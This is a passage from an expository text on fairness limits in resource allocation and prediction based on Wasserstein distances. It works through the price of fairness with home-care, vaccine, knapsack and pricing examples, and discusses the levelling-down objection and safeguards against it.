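Another approach is to choose how many places each group has at each outcome level, then choose who gets them. Wang and colleagues do this for predictions, with the groups' quantile functions as the variables. The average of two quantile functions is also a quantile function, and the distance between two groups' quantile functions is convex, so the limit is convex too. In the two-person example, (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same quantile function, so averaging their quantile functions leaves it unchanged.

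The whole problem is then convex if the cost of each person's outcome is a convex function of that outcome. But someone still has to assign people to ranks, and this is simple only under a further condition. Let C(z, y) be the cost of giving outcome y to a person with score z. The Spence–Mirrlees condition requires that:

∂²C/∂z∂y < 0

The condition means that raising the outcome adds less to the cost for people with higher scores. The lowest-cost assignment therefore gives the highest outcomes to the people with the highest scores. Squared prediction error, (z − y)², meets the condition because its cross-derivative is −2. Wang and colleagues also prove that sorting each group's outcomes never moves two groups further apart, so the search for an optimal assignment can be limited to those that keep each group's members in order of score.

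The same reasoning works for some real allocations. Suppose that within one group an hour of home care costs £20 in town and £30 in the countryside, and that the council wants to provide one care package of 8 hours and one of 2. Giving the larger package to the person in town costs £220 in total, while giving it to the person in the countryside costs £280. If people whose care costs less per hour have higher scores, the condition holds, and the council can plan the distribution of hours first and decide who gets which package afterwards.

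This requires that the good can be divided, that each person's amount can be set separately, and that anyone in a group could receive any of the group's planned amounts. Cash grants, energy credits and hours of tutoring often meet these conditions. Clinic sites don't, because one decision changes everyone's travel time, and neither do appointment schedules, because one patient's slot affects how long others wait. Guaranteeing a minimum only to rural patients would also break the simple assignment rule. Without such a guarantee, though, the cheapest solution may give the least to the hardest-to-reach people in every group, and a limit on differences between groups doesn't prevent this.

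### Indivisible goods and lotteries

Whole-number allocations add a second source of nonconvexity, which a lottery can remove. If the outcome is whether a person gets the good, W1 over all possible draws is the difference between the groups' average chances of getting it. These averages are linear in each person's chance, so a limit on W1 is linear too. More generally, if the decision-maker draws one allocation from a list, W1 between the groups' outcomes, pooled over all possible draws, is a convex function of the probabilities of the listed allocations. A coin flip between (0, 1) and (1, 0) keeps the distance at zero, unlike giving both people 0.5.

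This kind of fairness applies only before the draw. Averbakh and colleagues argue that it is still meaningful when the process repeats, such as when a food bank distributes boxes every day, because each group's long-run share approaches its expected share.

The choice of outcome can also hide neglect. Suppose one group needs 1 unit every day, while another needs 10 units on a tenth of days and nothing on the rest, so both average 1 unit a day. A policy fully serves the first group and never serves the second. If days without demand count as fully served, the second group's average fill rate is still 90%, and the W1 distance between the groups' daily fill rates is only 0.1. With unmet demand as the outcome, W1 is 1 unit and W2 is about 3.2 units, so the neglect is much easier to see.

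### When a separate operator responds

In the models so far, whoever cares about fairness controls the whole allocation. He et al. study two-level problems, in which a planner moves first and an operator responds by minimising its own cost. For example, a ride-hailing platform sets prices and incentives, but drivers decide which rides to accept or cancel. The planner has to anticipate the response and choose the policy that brings the groups' outcomes closest together within a budget.

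In the capacity model, the planner sets production capacity and the operator ships the goods. Suppose one site can hold up to 10 units of capacity, at £3 a unit, and communities A and B each need 10 units. Shipping costs £1 a unit to A and £2 to B, and each unit of unmet demand costs £5. The operator serves A first because it is cheaper to reach.

| Arrangement | Capacity | Units for A and B | Total cost | Distance in unmet demand |
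|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | 10 | 10 and 0 | £90 | 10 |
| Planner has £95, operator ships | 5 | 5 and 0 | £95 | 5 |
| Planner has £95 and controls shipping | 10 | 5 and 5 | £95 | 0 |

The planner who controls only capacity can narrow the gap only by keeping less capacity, which hurts A without helping B. If the planner also controlled shipping, they could close the gap completely at the same cost. A rule requiring the operator to split shipments evenly might therefore achieve more than any change in capacity.

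The operator's response also creates nonconvexity. If the site could hold 20 units, the distance would be 0 with no capacity, 10 with 10 units and 0 with 20. Each community has only one outcome here, so changing ranks can't be the cause.

The model breaks ties optimistically. If shipping to A and B cost the same, every split would be equally cheap for the operator, and the model would use the one that is best for the planner. A real operator would have no reason to choose that split, so the planner should check how the result changes under others.

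The other model of He and colleagues concerns prices. A wholesaler sets a separate price for each retailer, and each retailer serves one community and orders stock before it knows the demand. Let r be the retail price, x the wholesale price, b the retailer's extra cost for each unit it is short and h its cost for each unit left over. The retailer's cheapest order is just large enough to cover demand with this probability:

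(b + r − x) / (b + h + r)

With r = £7, b = £2 and h = £1, a wholesale price of £4 gives a probability of 50%, and a price of £1 gives 80%. If demand in each community is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units, a retailer paying £4 orders 50 units and leaves an average of 12.5 units of demand unmet, while a retailer paying £1 orders 80 and leaves an average of 2 unmet. If one retailer pays £4 and another pays £1, the wholesaler can bring the distance between their communities' outcomes to zero by cutting the first price to £1 or raising the second to £4. Raising the price earns the wholesaler more, so a tight profit requirement could rule out the price cut, which would leave both communities well supplied.

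## What the fairness limit costs in efficiency

The price of fairness is the share of efficiency that a decision-maker gives up by imposing a fairness requirement. For a limit of δ, it is:

price of fairness = (V* − V(δ)) / V*

Here V* is the highest efficiency without the limit, and V(δ) is the highest efficiency with it, which is the height of the trade-off curve at δ. If the objective is a cost, the price is the rise in cost caused by the limit, divided by the lowest cost without it.

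Every allocation that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one, so the efficiency loss never rises as the limit δ grows. The loss reaches zero when δ equals D, the distance between the groups under the most efficient allocation. The efficiency allowance ε is the largest loss allowed.

### When a mean limit costs just as much

Suppose a council has 10 hours of care to share among four people and can give nobody more than 4. Each of the two members of group A gains 2 units of benefit per hour, and each of the two members of group B gains 1. A person's outcome is their total benefit. The combined benefit is highest when both members of A get 4 hours and the members of B split the other 2 equally. A's members then gain 8 each and B's gain 1 each, so the combined benefit is 18 and the W1 distance between the groups' outcomes is 7.

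To find the best total under a limit, let a be the number of hours that group A receives, which leaves 10 − a for group B. The mean gap is (2a − (10 − a))/2. Setting this equal to δ gives a = (10 + 2δ)/3, and the total benefit is:

2a + (10 − a) = 10 + a = (40 + 2δ)/3

If each group divides its hours evenly, the gap is the same at both ranks, so the Wasserstein distance of every order equals the mean gap. The distance can never be smaller than the mean gap, so no other allocation with the same mean gap has a smaller distance. A mean limit and a Wasserstein limit therefore reduce efficiency by the same amount here.

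| Limit δ | Hours for each member of A | Hours for each member of B | Benefits in A and B | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 8 and 1 | 18 | 0% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 and 2 | 16 | 11% |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 and 2.5 | 15 | 17% |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and 3 | 14 | 22% |
| 0 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 3.33 and 3.33 | 13.33 | 26% |

The trade-off curve is a straight line, so each one-unit reduction in δ lowers the benefit by two-thirds of a unit. Allowing a 10% loss of benefit reduces the distance between the groups only from 7 to 4.3. In the penalty form, the distance stays at 7 for any λ below 2/3 and falls to zero for any λ above 2/3.

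The efficiency loss also depends on which outcome the council compares. If it compared hours instead of benefits, parity would mean 2.5 hours for everyone, and the loss would be 17% instead of 26%.

The efficiency loss can be larger when resources must be allocated in whole units. If the council can allocate only whole hours, the best allocation with exact parity gives A's members 1 and 2 hours and B's members 2 and 4. The total outcome falls to 12, a loss of 33%, and one hour goes unused because giving it to anyone would make the two groups' distributions differ. With δ at 0.5, the council can give that hour to the member of B who has 2 hours, which raises the total outcome to 13.

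The same loss can also be a large or small percentage, depending on the starting point. Suppose each of the four people already receives 10 units of benefit from their family and the council counts this in its total. The best total is then 58. Exact parity still reduces it by 4.67 units, but the percentage loss drops from 26% to 8%. Percentage losses from two studies are comparable only if both measure efficiency from a similar starting point.

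### When the group means already match

Another council has 8 hours available. One member of group A gains 2 units per hour and the other gains 0.5, and each can use up to 4 hours. Both members of group B gain 2 units per hour but can use only 2 hours each. The plan with the highest total benefit, 16 units, gives 4 hours to the first member of A, 2 hours to each member of B and nothing to the second member of A. The members of A then gain 8 and 0 units, and the members of B gain 4 each.

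Both groups average 4, so even a limit of zero on the difference in means doesn't reduce efficiency. But the Wasserstein distance W1 is 4, because group A is 4 units behind the other group at the lower rank and 4 units ahead at the upper one. Any limit on W1 below 4 therefore reduces efficiency.

Let y be the benefit of the member of A who gains least from care. Each unit of y takes 2 hours, which would produce 4 units for anyone else, so the total can be at most 16 − 3y. The fairness limit puts another ceiling on the total. Let x be the other A member's benefit and let z₁ and z₂ be B's lower and higher benefits. A W1 of at most δ requires (z₁ − y) + (x − z₂) ≤ 2δ. Since z₂ can't exceed 4:

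total = x + y + z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2δ + 2y + 2z₂ ≤ 2δ + 2y + 8

The first ceiling falls as y rises and the second one rises, so the highest total is where they meet, at y = (8 − 2δ)/5:

best total = (56 + 6δ)/5

With δ = 1.5, the best total benefit is 13, a loss of 19%. Exact parity gives a total of 11.2, a loss of 30%. Lowering δ by one unit reduces the total by 1.2 units, almost twice as much as in the 10-hour example, because the extra care goes to someone who gains only a quarter as much from it as the others do.

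Several allocations reach the total of 13:

| A's benefits | B's benefits | Mean gap | W1 | W2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 4 and 4 | 1.5, in B's favour | 1.5 | 2.12 |
| 5.5 and 1 | 4 and 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 and 1 | 4 and 1 | 1.5, in A's favour | 1.5 | 2.12 |

The first of these gives everyone 2 hours. It also creates a gap of 1.5 between the groups' means, which were equal before, and a solver could return it as easily as the others. So a council that limits only W1 might have to explain why its fairness rule made the averages unequal.

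Using W2 avoids this without lowering the best total. A W2 limit of 1.5 rules out the allocations in the top and bottom rows and leaves the one with equal means. For every δ between 0 and 4, the best total is the same under W2 as under W1, and the W2 solution has a gap of exactly δ at both ranks, in opposite directions, so the means stay equal. Adding a mean limit of zero to the W1 limit would also keep the means equal.

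In the middle row's allocation, one member of A gets 2.5 units less than under the most efficient plan, one member of B gets 1.5 less, and the person who had nothing gets 1 unit. The net loss of 3 units is the price of fairness, and whether the gain justifies that loss is a moral question.

### The barycentre formula for predictions

For predictions with squared error, the price has an exact formula. Suppose a model predicts as accurately as possible and knows each person's group. Let F⁻¹ and G⁻¹ be the quantile functions of its predictions for groups A and B, and let p_A and p_B be the groups' shares of the population. The W2 barycentre of the two groups has this quantile function:

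M(y) = p_A F⁻¹(y) + p_B G⁻¹(y)

At each rank, M is the average of the two groups' predictions, weighted by group size. To reach exact parity with the smallest increase in squared error, the decision-maker moves everyone's prediction to the value of M at their rank.

A positive δ requires only part of this movement. Wang and colleagues split the added error into the average squared change in M and p_A p_B times the average squared change in the gap between the groups. Changing M adds error without bringing the groups closer, so the best solution leaves M alone and reduces only the gap. Under a W2 limit, every gap shrinks to the fraction δ/D of its original size, which gives:

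added squared error = p_A p_B (D − δ)²

Exact parity adds p_A p_B D² to the average squared error, and a limit of δ adds (1 − δ/D)² times that amount. Closing a fifth of the distance between the groups therefore adds 4% as much error as exact parity does, and closing half of it adds 25% as much. Suppose two groups of equal size are 2 units apart and the best model has an average squared error of 4. Exact parity raises the error to 5, an increase of 25%, while a limit of δ = 1 raises it to 4.25, an increase of about 6%.

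A W1 limit reduces each gap by a common amount t, or to zero if the gap is smaller than t, and the added error is p_A p_B times the average squared reduction. A W∞ limit adds p_A p_B times the average squared excess of the gaps over δ. If the home care hours from earlier sections were predictions for two groups of equal size, parity would add 0.625 to the squared error. Halving W1, W2 or W∞ would add about 0.14, 0.16 or 0.13 respectively, which is roughly a quarter of that amount or less.

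The factor p_A p_B is 0.25 for groups of equal size and 0.09 when one group makes up 90% of the population, so parity adds less error on average when one group is small. However, the small group's predictions change more. With a 90:10 split and a gap of 10 units, the minority's predictions move by 9 units and the majority's by 1.

With more than two groups, the decision-maker can still move every group the same fraction of the way to the barycentre. All distances then shrink by that fraction, and the added error is again (1 − δ/D)² times what parity would add, where D is the distance between the two groups furthest apart. This may add more error than necessary, because groups already close to each other don't need to move as much. Wang and colleagues also give a simpler rule, keeping every group within δ/2 of the barycentre, which always meets the limit.

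### Why budgets and capacities break the formula

Applying the barycentre rule to the two care examples produces allocations that the councils can't provide:

| | 10-hour example | 8-hour example |
|---|---|---|
| A's benefits in the most efficient plan | 8 and 8 | 8 and 0 |
| B's benefits in the most efficient plan | 1 and 1 | 4 and 4 |
| Barycentre for both groups | 4.5 and 4.5 | 6 and 2 |
| Hours needed | 13.5 | 11 |
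| Highest individual need in B | 4.5 hours, with a cap of 4 | 3 hours, with a cap of 2 |

Giving one person an extra hour of care means taking it from someone else, whereas one person's prediction can be raised without lowering anyone else's. If the person who receives the hour gains less from it than the other person loses, the total benefit falls, and so does the weighted average of the two groups' outcomes. The barycentre formula depends on that average staying the same.

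Prediction and allocation also differ in how much efficiency is lost in the first step toward parity. Squared error is lowest at the best prediction, where its curve is flat, so a small change adds almost no error. The best allocation of a fixed budget usually lies at a corner, with some people at their cap and others at zero. Each hour moved away from that corner loses the same amount of efficiency until a new cap or budget starts to bind. Closing half the distance between groups therefore causes a quarter of the efficiency loss of full parity for predictions, but half of it in both care examples.

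A decision-maker who expects a quarter based on the prediction literature could therefore set δ too low. It is safer to solve the allocation problem for several values of δ and see how efficiency changes.

### Accuracy lost in tests on real data

Ye and colleagues measured the trade-off for linear prediction models on two American datasets. The first is the crime data on 1,994 communities mentioned earlier, grouped by whether their share of Black residents is above or below a threshold. The second covers 20,649 law students, grouped as white or non-white, and the models predict their grades. Ye and colleagues trained each model on 70% of the data, tested it on the remaining 30%, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

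The researchers allowed squared error to rise by 5% to 100% on the crime data and by 1% to 20% on the student data. On both datasets, their method brought the W2 distance close to zero with what they describe as a relatively small increase in error, and this held for both training and test data. It also achieved a smaller W2 distance than two existing methods, one that compares group averages and one that limits the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The comparison favours their method because neither of the others aims to reduce W2.

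The results for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance are more informative, because Ye and colleagues' method didn't minimise it directly. Methods based on group averages did well when the researchers allowed only a small increase in error, but allowing more error did not improve their results further. The method based on W2 continued to reduce the distance. The 8-hour care example is an extreme case of the same pattern, since a rule about averages requires no further changes once the averages match.

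These models are linear and use the same coefficients for everybody, so they can't move the predictions at each rank independently. The barycentre formula therefore doesn't give the exact loss in efficiency from imposing the fairness limit on them.

### Vaccines in Georgia

The most realistic test so far of allocation under a Wasserstein limit is Ye and colleagues' study of COVID-19 vaccines in the US state of Georgia. It uses census data, but the allocation is hypothetical. The planner has enough doses for 20% of the state's population and decides what share of each county's residents to cover. Counties with at least 50,000 people form the urban group, and the rest form the rural group.

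Because older people are more vulnerable to the disease, the study ties each county's supply to its number of residents aged 65 and over. Each county must get between 0.8 and 2 times what it would receive if the state divided all doses in proportion to that number.

The outcome is a county's coverage rate. Efficiency is the geometric mean of all counties' coverage rates, and proportional fairness between counties maximises it. Ye and colleagues minimised the W2 distance between urban and rural coverage for efficiency allowances of 10%, 20%, 26.7% and 30%. They compared the results with max-min fairness between the groups, which maximises the lower of the two groups' geometric means subject to the same allowance.

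Both methods reduced the disparity, but the Wasserstein method left a smaller W2 distance than max-min fairness at every allowance compared, and could bring the distance almost to zero. The max-min solution stopped changing at an allowance of 26.7%, when the two distributions still differed visibly. By then the lower group's geometric mean was as high as it could go, so a larger allowance couldn't help. Max-min fairness also doesn't aim to make the spread of coverage similar in the two groups.

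An allowance of 30% lets the geometric mean of the groups' coverage rates fall by 30%, which can happen without reducing the number of people vaccinated. Suppose a state has 20,000 doses for two counties, one of 90,000 people and one of 10,000. The geometric mean is highest when each county gets 10,000 doses, which covers 11% of the large county and 100% of the small one. Covering 20% of each county instead lowers the geometric mean from 33% to 20%, a drop of 40%, but vaccinates the same number of people.

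With more counties, and without the minimum and maximum supplies, the plan with the highest geometric mean still gives every county the same number of doses, whatever its population. This is because the objective gives every county equal weight, even though one percentage point of coverage takes 100 doses in a county of 10,000 people and 10,000 doses in a county of a million. Part of the disparity that the Wasserstein method removes therefore comes from the study's definition of efficiency. A planner who measured efficiency by lives saved could find that the fairness limit reduces it by a very different amount.

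The distance also gives every county equal weight, whatever its population. Suppose the urban group has a county of 900,000 people with 10% coverage and a county of 100,000 with 30%, while the rural group has two counties of 20,000, one with 10% coverage and the other with 30%. The distance between the groups is then zero. But if each resident counts equally and has their county's coverage rate as an outcome, 90% of urban residents have a rate of 10%, compared with half of rural residents, and W1 is 8 percentage points. Weighting each county by its population would fix this without changing the rest of the method.

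### A knapsack test

The goal in a knapsack problem is to choose the items with the highest total value while keeping their total weight within a fixed capacity. It is a simple model of many funding decisions, with costs as weights and a budget as the capacity. Ye and colleagues generated 1,000 items, half in each of two groups, with weights between 1 and 100. An item's value was its weight plus a random bonus of 10 to 30 in one group and 20 to 60 in the other. The capacity was half the total weight of all the items.

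The outcome was an item's value if chosen and zero otherwise. The most valuable selection included 47% of the items in the low-bonus group and 85.8% in the high-bonus group, and the W2 distance between the groups was 57.09 units of value. Ye and colleagues then allowed efficiency losses of 1%, 5% and 10%. The distance fell substantially, and at 5% and 10% the selection included the same share of items from both groups.

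Closing a gap of almost 39 percentage points while losing at most 5% of the total value is a good result, but the way the researchers generated the items made it easier. Two selections that fill the capacity have the same total weight, so only their bonuses can differ, and the fairness limit can reduce only that part of the total value. If the high-bonus items had been worth several times as much per unit of weight, equal selection rates would have reduced the total value much more.

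Equal selection rates also don't guarantee a W2 distance of zero, since the chosen items in one group can still be worth more than those in the other. The result supports the more modest conclusion that when many options are almost equally good, a decision-maker can replace some of them with little loss of efficiency.

Both the vaccine study and the knapsack test used an approximate method, which doesn't guarantee the smallest distance for a given allowed loss of efficiency. Reaching a particular distance may therefore require a somewhat smaller loss than the loss in these experiments.

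### Capacity and wholesale prices

He and colleagues define the price of fairness in their two-level models as the share by which the planner's budget exceeds the lowest possible expected cost. For both capacity planning and wholesale pricing, they compared an exact solver with a faster algorithm of their own. The faster algorithm found solutions with distances close to the smallest the budget allowed, including for instances where the exact solver found no feasible solution within four hours.

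In the earlier capacity example, the lowest cost was £90, with a distance of 10 between the unmet demands of communities A and B. If the planner controls only capacity, each unit of capacity they remove raises the total cost by £1 and closes the distance by one unit. If they also control shipping, each unit they redirect from A to B costs £1 as well, but it closes the distance by two. The lowest costs for a distance of δ are therefore:

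planner controls capacity only: 100 − δ

planner controls capacity and shipping: 95 − δ/2

Exact parity costs 11% in the first arrangement, where neither community then receives anything, and 5.6% in the second, where each receives 5 units.

Wholesale pricing behaves more like prediction. Suppose that a wholesaler pays £3 to produce each unit and sells to two retailers, one of which charges its customers £17 and the other £7. The retailers' other costs and the demand in each community are the same as in the earlier pricing example. If x is the wholesale price, the retailers order 5(19 − x) and 10(9 − x) units. The wholesaler's profit is highest when it charges them £11 and £6:

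| Wholesaler's aim | Wholesale prices | Orders | Average unmet demand | Profit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | £11.00 and £6.00 | 40 and 30 | 18.0 and 24.5 | £410.00 | 0% |
| Half the difference in orders | £11.33 and £5.67 | 38.3 and 33.3 | 19.0 and 22.2 | £408.33 | 0.4% |
| Equal orders | £11.67 and £5.33 | 36.7 and 36.7 | 20.1 and 20.1 | £403.33 | 1.6% |

Equal orders give both communities the same distribution of unmet demand, so the Wasserstein distance is zero, with an efficiency loss of 1.6%. Going halfway to equal orders causes a quarter of that loss. The wholesaler starts from prices it can move in either direction, and its profit curve is flat at the top, so small price changes barely reduce profit. The capacity planner starts with the site full, at a corner of the feasible set, and loses the same amount of efficiency for each unit by which it reduces the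 distance. In a real problem, checking which budgets and caps bind at the most efficient allocation gives a first indication of which pattern to expect.

### Bounds for other fairness rules

A bound on the price of fairness is a worst-case guarantee that holds for a whole class of problems. Proportional fairness has a simple one. Let uᵢ* be person i's benefit under the proportionally fair allocation and uᵢ their benefit under any other feasible allocation. If amounts are divisible and the set of possible benefits is convex, then for n people:

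Σ uᵢ/uᵢ* ≤ n

If the sum were larger than n, a small step towards the other allocation would raise the sum of the logarithms, so the original allocation wouldn't be proportionally fair. So nobody's benefit can exceed n times what proportional fairness gives them. The highest possible total is then at most n times the proportionally fair total, which means proportional fairness loses at most a fraction 1 − 1/n of the highest possible total. This bound is 50% for two people and 75% for four, but 99% for a hundred, which is too weak to be useful.

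Max-min fairness has no such protection. Suppose that two people share a budget without caps, and an hour is worth 1 unit to one of them and s units to the other, with s below 1. Max-min fairness gives them equal benefits, and its price is:

(1 − s)/(1 + s)

The efficiency loss is 33% when s is 0.5 and 82% when s is 0.1, and it approaches 100% as s approaches zero. Proportional fairness would divide the hours equally, so its loss would stay below 50%.

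Neither rule is a Wasserstein limit, and neither bound applies to one. An allocation that satisfies either rule between individuals can still leave the groups apart. The two care examples allow a direct comparison:

| Rule | Price, 10-hour example | W1 left | Price, 8-hour example | W1 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal group means | 26% | 0 | 0% | 4 |
| Proportional fairness between individuals | 17% | 2.5 | 19% | 1.5 |
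| Exact parity (δ = 0) | 26% | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| Max-min fairness between individuals | 26% | 0 | 38% | 0.33 |

The table's results for equal group means in the 10-hour example are calculated assuming that each group divides its hours evenly. The results for max-min fairness in the 8-hour example are calculated assuming that the other three people equally share the hours left after the lowest benefit is raised as far as possible.

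In the 8-hour example, max-min fairness reduces efficiency more than exact parity does, because it gives 4 hours to the person who gains least from them. It also doesn't make the groups' outcomes identical. This ranking doesn't always hold. If everyone gained the same from an hour, no rule in the table would reduce efficiency.

When each group has one member, exact parity and max-min fairness give the same result in the uncapped example above. The price of a Wasserstein limit of zero can therefore also come as close to 100% as you like. A positive δ does give a guarantee if outcomes are proportional to the amounts allocated and nobody has a guaranteed minimum. Cutting everyone's amount by the same percentage then cuts the distance by that percentage too, so the decision-maker can always meet the limit by scaling down the most efficient allocation:

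price of fairness ≤ 1 − δ/D

This bound holds for every order q, but it is very loose because scaling down leaves part of the budget unused. In the 10-hour example, D is 7, so for δ = 3.5 the bound is 50%, while the actual efficiency loss is only 13%.

A better bound is available to a decision-maker who has already found an allocation with exact parity, at a price of P. If this allocation and the most efficient one rank the members of each group in the same order, amounts are divisible and efficiency is linear, then a weighted average of the two meets any limit in between. Its price is:

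P × (1 − δ/D)

In both care examples, the best allocation loses exactly this much efficiency. It loses less in problems whose trade-off curve bends, such as the wholesaler's.

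## Unequal needs and making people worse off

A low price of fairness doesn't show that a fairness limit is justified, because the loss of efficiency can be the same whether the care goes to somebody else or to nobody. The moral argument for equal outcome distributions assumes that the gap between the groups is unjust, that the outcome being compared is the right one to equalise, and that closing the gap is worth the resulting losses. If any of these assumptions is false, a smaller distance may not be an improvement.

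### Which gaps are unjust

The Wasserstein distance depends only on the groups' outcomes, so it is the same whether a gap comes from discrimination, illness, bad luck or choice. Suppose a council provides fewer hours of home care to one group because more of its members live with relatives and turn the service down. Nobody has treated anyone unfairly, but to meet a strict limit the council would have to press care on people who don't want it or withdraw care from the other group.

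Philosophers disagree about how much the cause of an inequality matters. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit 1995) distinguishes two kinds of egalitarian. Telic egalitarians believe that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others, even if nobody is to blame. Deontic egalitarians object to inequality only as an injustice, which involves wrongdoing, so they may not object to natural differences in health. According to Parfit, most egalitarians of either kind are unconcerned about inequalities that result from people's own choices.

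Even a gap that nobody deserves might not call for equal outcomes. If one neighbourhood has more hours of care only because a charity happened to open there, its residents have no special claim to the extra hours. But as Parfit points out, this only removes an objection to redistribution. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total benefit, would also redistribute the hours, but would give them to whoever gains most, so the case for equality needs a further reason.

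O'Neill (2008) argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* that this reason lies in how inequality affects the way people live together. It can stigmatise those with less, weaken their self-respect, make them servile and allow others to dominate them. These effects support a limit on gaps between groups better than the telic principle does. If inequality is bad in itself, a gap between two members of the same group is just as bad as one between groups, but the limit ignores it. A lasting gap between racial groups, however, can mark one of them as inferior, while a similar gap between two neighbours usually doesn't. The first premise is therefore most plausible for groups that already differ in status or power.

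### Levelling down

Suppose that the two members of group A receive 6 hours of care each and the two members of group B receive 4. The Wasserstein distance between the groups is then 2 hours for every order q. Suppose also that the council can't transfer hours, perhaps because the groups live too far apart to share staff, and can't raise B's hours either. The only way to reach δ = 0 is to cut A's members to 4 hours each. This levelling down reduces the total from 20 hours to 16, a loss of 20%, and nobody in B gains anything.

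A loss to A is not levelling down if it makes a gain to B possible. An optimiser that maximises total benefit will waste hours only when it has no better way to meet the limit. The risk of levelling down is greater when the objective is to minimise cost, because withholding care from A is cheaper than providing more to B.

The distance also doesn't show which group has more. If A's members had 4 hours and B's had 6, it would still be 2. A council that adopts the limit because B has received too little for years can't tell from the distance whether B is still behind or has moved ahead. It would also have to rate a plan that puts B one hour ahead the same as one that leaves B one hour behind.

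### Equality and priority

Parfit's Levelling Down Objection applies to anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself. If inequality is bad in itself, its disappearance must be good in at least one way, however it comes about. A storm that destroyed A's extra hours would then be good in one way, even though it helped nobody. In one of Parfit's examples, blinding everyone who can see would also be good in one way, because it would make them equal to the blind.

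Many egalitarians reply that equality is only one value among several. They can say that 16 equal hours are worse overall than 20 unequal ones, because the loss of care outweighs the gain in equality. Parfit (2012) argues that this does not answer the objection. A moral theory can reach the right overall verdict and still be implausible because of what it counts as an improvement.

Parfit's alternative is the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. He compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe whether or not anyone else is lower down. Similarly, someone with 4 hours of care has a strong claim to more even if nobody else has 6.

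One way to express the priority view in an optimisation problem is to maximise Σ g(uᵢ), where g always rises with a person's benefit uᵢ but more slowly at higher levels. Alpha fairness with α above zero has this form. Cutting A's hours from 6 to 4 always lowers the sum, so this objective alone never favours levelling down. It can still favour transfers that reduce total benefit. If benefit is measured in hours and g is the square root, a small transfer raises the sum whenever B gains at least 0.82 hours for each hour A gives up.

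In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin defends equality. He traces the objection's force to a principle he calls the Slogan, which holds that one situation can't be worse than another in any respect if it is worse for no one. He rejects the Slogan because it conflicts with other convictions, such as the idea that people should fare in proportion to what they deserve. For example, a reward for a wrongdoer can seem bad even if it harms no one. He regards undeserved inequality as bad because it is unfair, and he accepts that levelling down removes some of that unfairness.

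Temkin also denies that the priority view is a form of egalitarianism. If A's members went from 6 hours to 60 and B's stayed at 4, the priority view would count this as an improvement, but the Wasserstein distance would rise from 2 to 56. Someone who objects to such a gap in itself needs a measure that compares the groups.

O'Neill's reply depends on the effects of inequality. He compares a society where half the people are at 100 and half are at 150 to one where everyone is at 99. If the first is divided by class, with servility and exploitation, the second may be preferable even though everyone in it is worse off. He adds that deontic egalitarians also face the objection if they believe in a duty to promote equal distributions.

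His reply is much stronger for some goods than for others. Places at elite schools can give one group power over another, so reducing that advantage may help the second group, but cutting A's home care is unlikely to improve anyone's standing in B. Temkin's argument covers both cases, but it gives only one reason for equality, which the loss of four hours of care could easily outweigh. Neither reply supports setting δ to zero regardless of how much people lose.

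### Levelling down by algorithms

Prediction models can level down too. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that many methods for fair machine learning level down because they define fairness only as a small gap between groups. The paper calls this definition "strict egalitarianism by default" because most developers never chose it as a moral position.

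Suppose a screening model finds 90% of cancers in group A and 70% in group B. A developer can equalise the rates by finding more cancers in B, missing more in A, or both. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to any loss to A that doesn't help B. In their view, imposing such a loss harms patients needlessly, shows a lack of equal concern and wastes a chance to reduce real disadvantage. They also argue that it is wrong under most theories of justice, including egalitarian theories that recognise values other than equality.

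They propose a minimum rate for every group. If the model had to find at least 80% of cancers in each group, missing more cancers in A would not help meet the requirement, so the developer would have to improve detection in B. They accept that wider social benefits could in principle justify levelling down, but find that developers rarely collect the evidence to show this.

Levelling down means making one group worse off without benefiting another. In an allocation, unused capacity is a clearer sign of levelling down than a fall in group A's outcomes, because an hour taken from A may go to group B.

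### Safeguards against levelling down

The efficiency allowance used by Ye and colleagues limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. With ε = 10%, the total in the example can fall to 18 hours. An optimiser that minimises the distance will use the whole allowance to cut A's members to 5 hours each, although B gains nothing.

A floor on each group's average welfare protects groups separately, and its level determines how much can be transferred between them. In the earlier example with 10 hours to share, A's members gained 8 units each under the most efficient plan and B's gained 1. A floor of 8 for A would block every transfer, while a floor of 6 would allow B's members to reach 2 units each and leave a distance of 4. A floor on an average also doesn't protect every member of the group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) reports cases in which constraints meant to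 increase fairness made some subgroups significantly worse off.

A one-sided distance restores the missing sign. If F⁻¹ and G⁻¹ are the quantile functions of A and B, B's shortfall is:

∫₀¹ max(F⁻¹(y) − G⁻¹(y), 0) dy

This counts only the ranks at which B is behind A. Swapping F⁻¹ and G⁻¹ gives A's shortfall. The two shortfalls add up to W1, and their absolute difference is the mean gap. In the original home care example, with 2, 4, 6 and 8 hours in A and 4, 5, 5 and 6 in B, each group has a shortfall of 0.75 hours. A council can limit one group's shortfall more strictly than the other's.

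However, a one-sided distance doesn't prevent levelling down. Cutting A's care from 6 hours to 4 reduces B's shortfall from 2 hours to zero. Measuring B's shortfall against a fixed benchmark, such as the hours A received before the reform, solves this problem because only more care for B can then reduce the shortfall.

Stochastic dominance gives a stricter version of the same idea. One distribution first-order dominates another if its outcome is at least as high at every rank, which makes its one-sided shortfall zero. Requiring each group's new distribution to dominate its old one rules out levelling down, but also any transfer that lowers the outcome at any rank in the group giving up hours. Second-order dominance is weaker, requiring only that the group's average shortfall below t be no larger than the benchmark's for every threshold t. If the benchmark is 4, 5, 5 and 6 hours, giving four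 people 5 hours each fails first-order dominance because the best-off person has less than 6, but passes second-order dominance because the worst-off person has more than 4.

Second-order dominance over a fixed benchmark also has a computational advantage over a Wasserstein limit, which usually isn't convex. Dominance limits the average shortfall below each threshold. That shortfall is a convex function of the outcomes, so the requirement is convex if outcomes are linear in the allocation.

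Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, first discard every policy for which some alternative would help one group without hurting the other. The decision-maker then chooses the fairest of the remaining policies, which form the Pareto frontier. This rules out levelling down between groups. In the example without transfers, only the original allocation is on the frontier, so the distance stays at 2.

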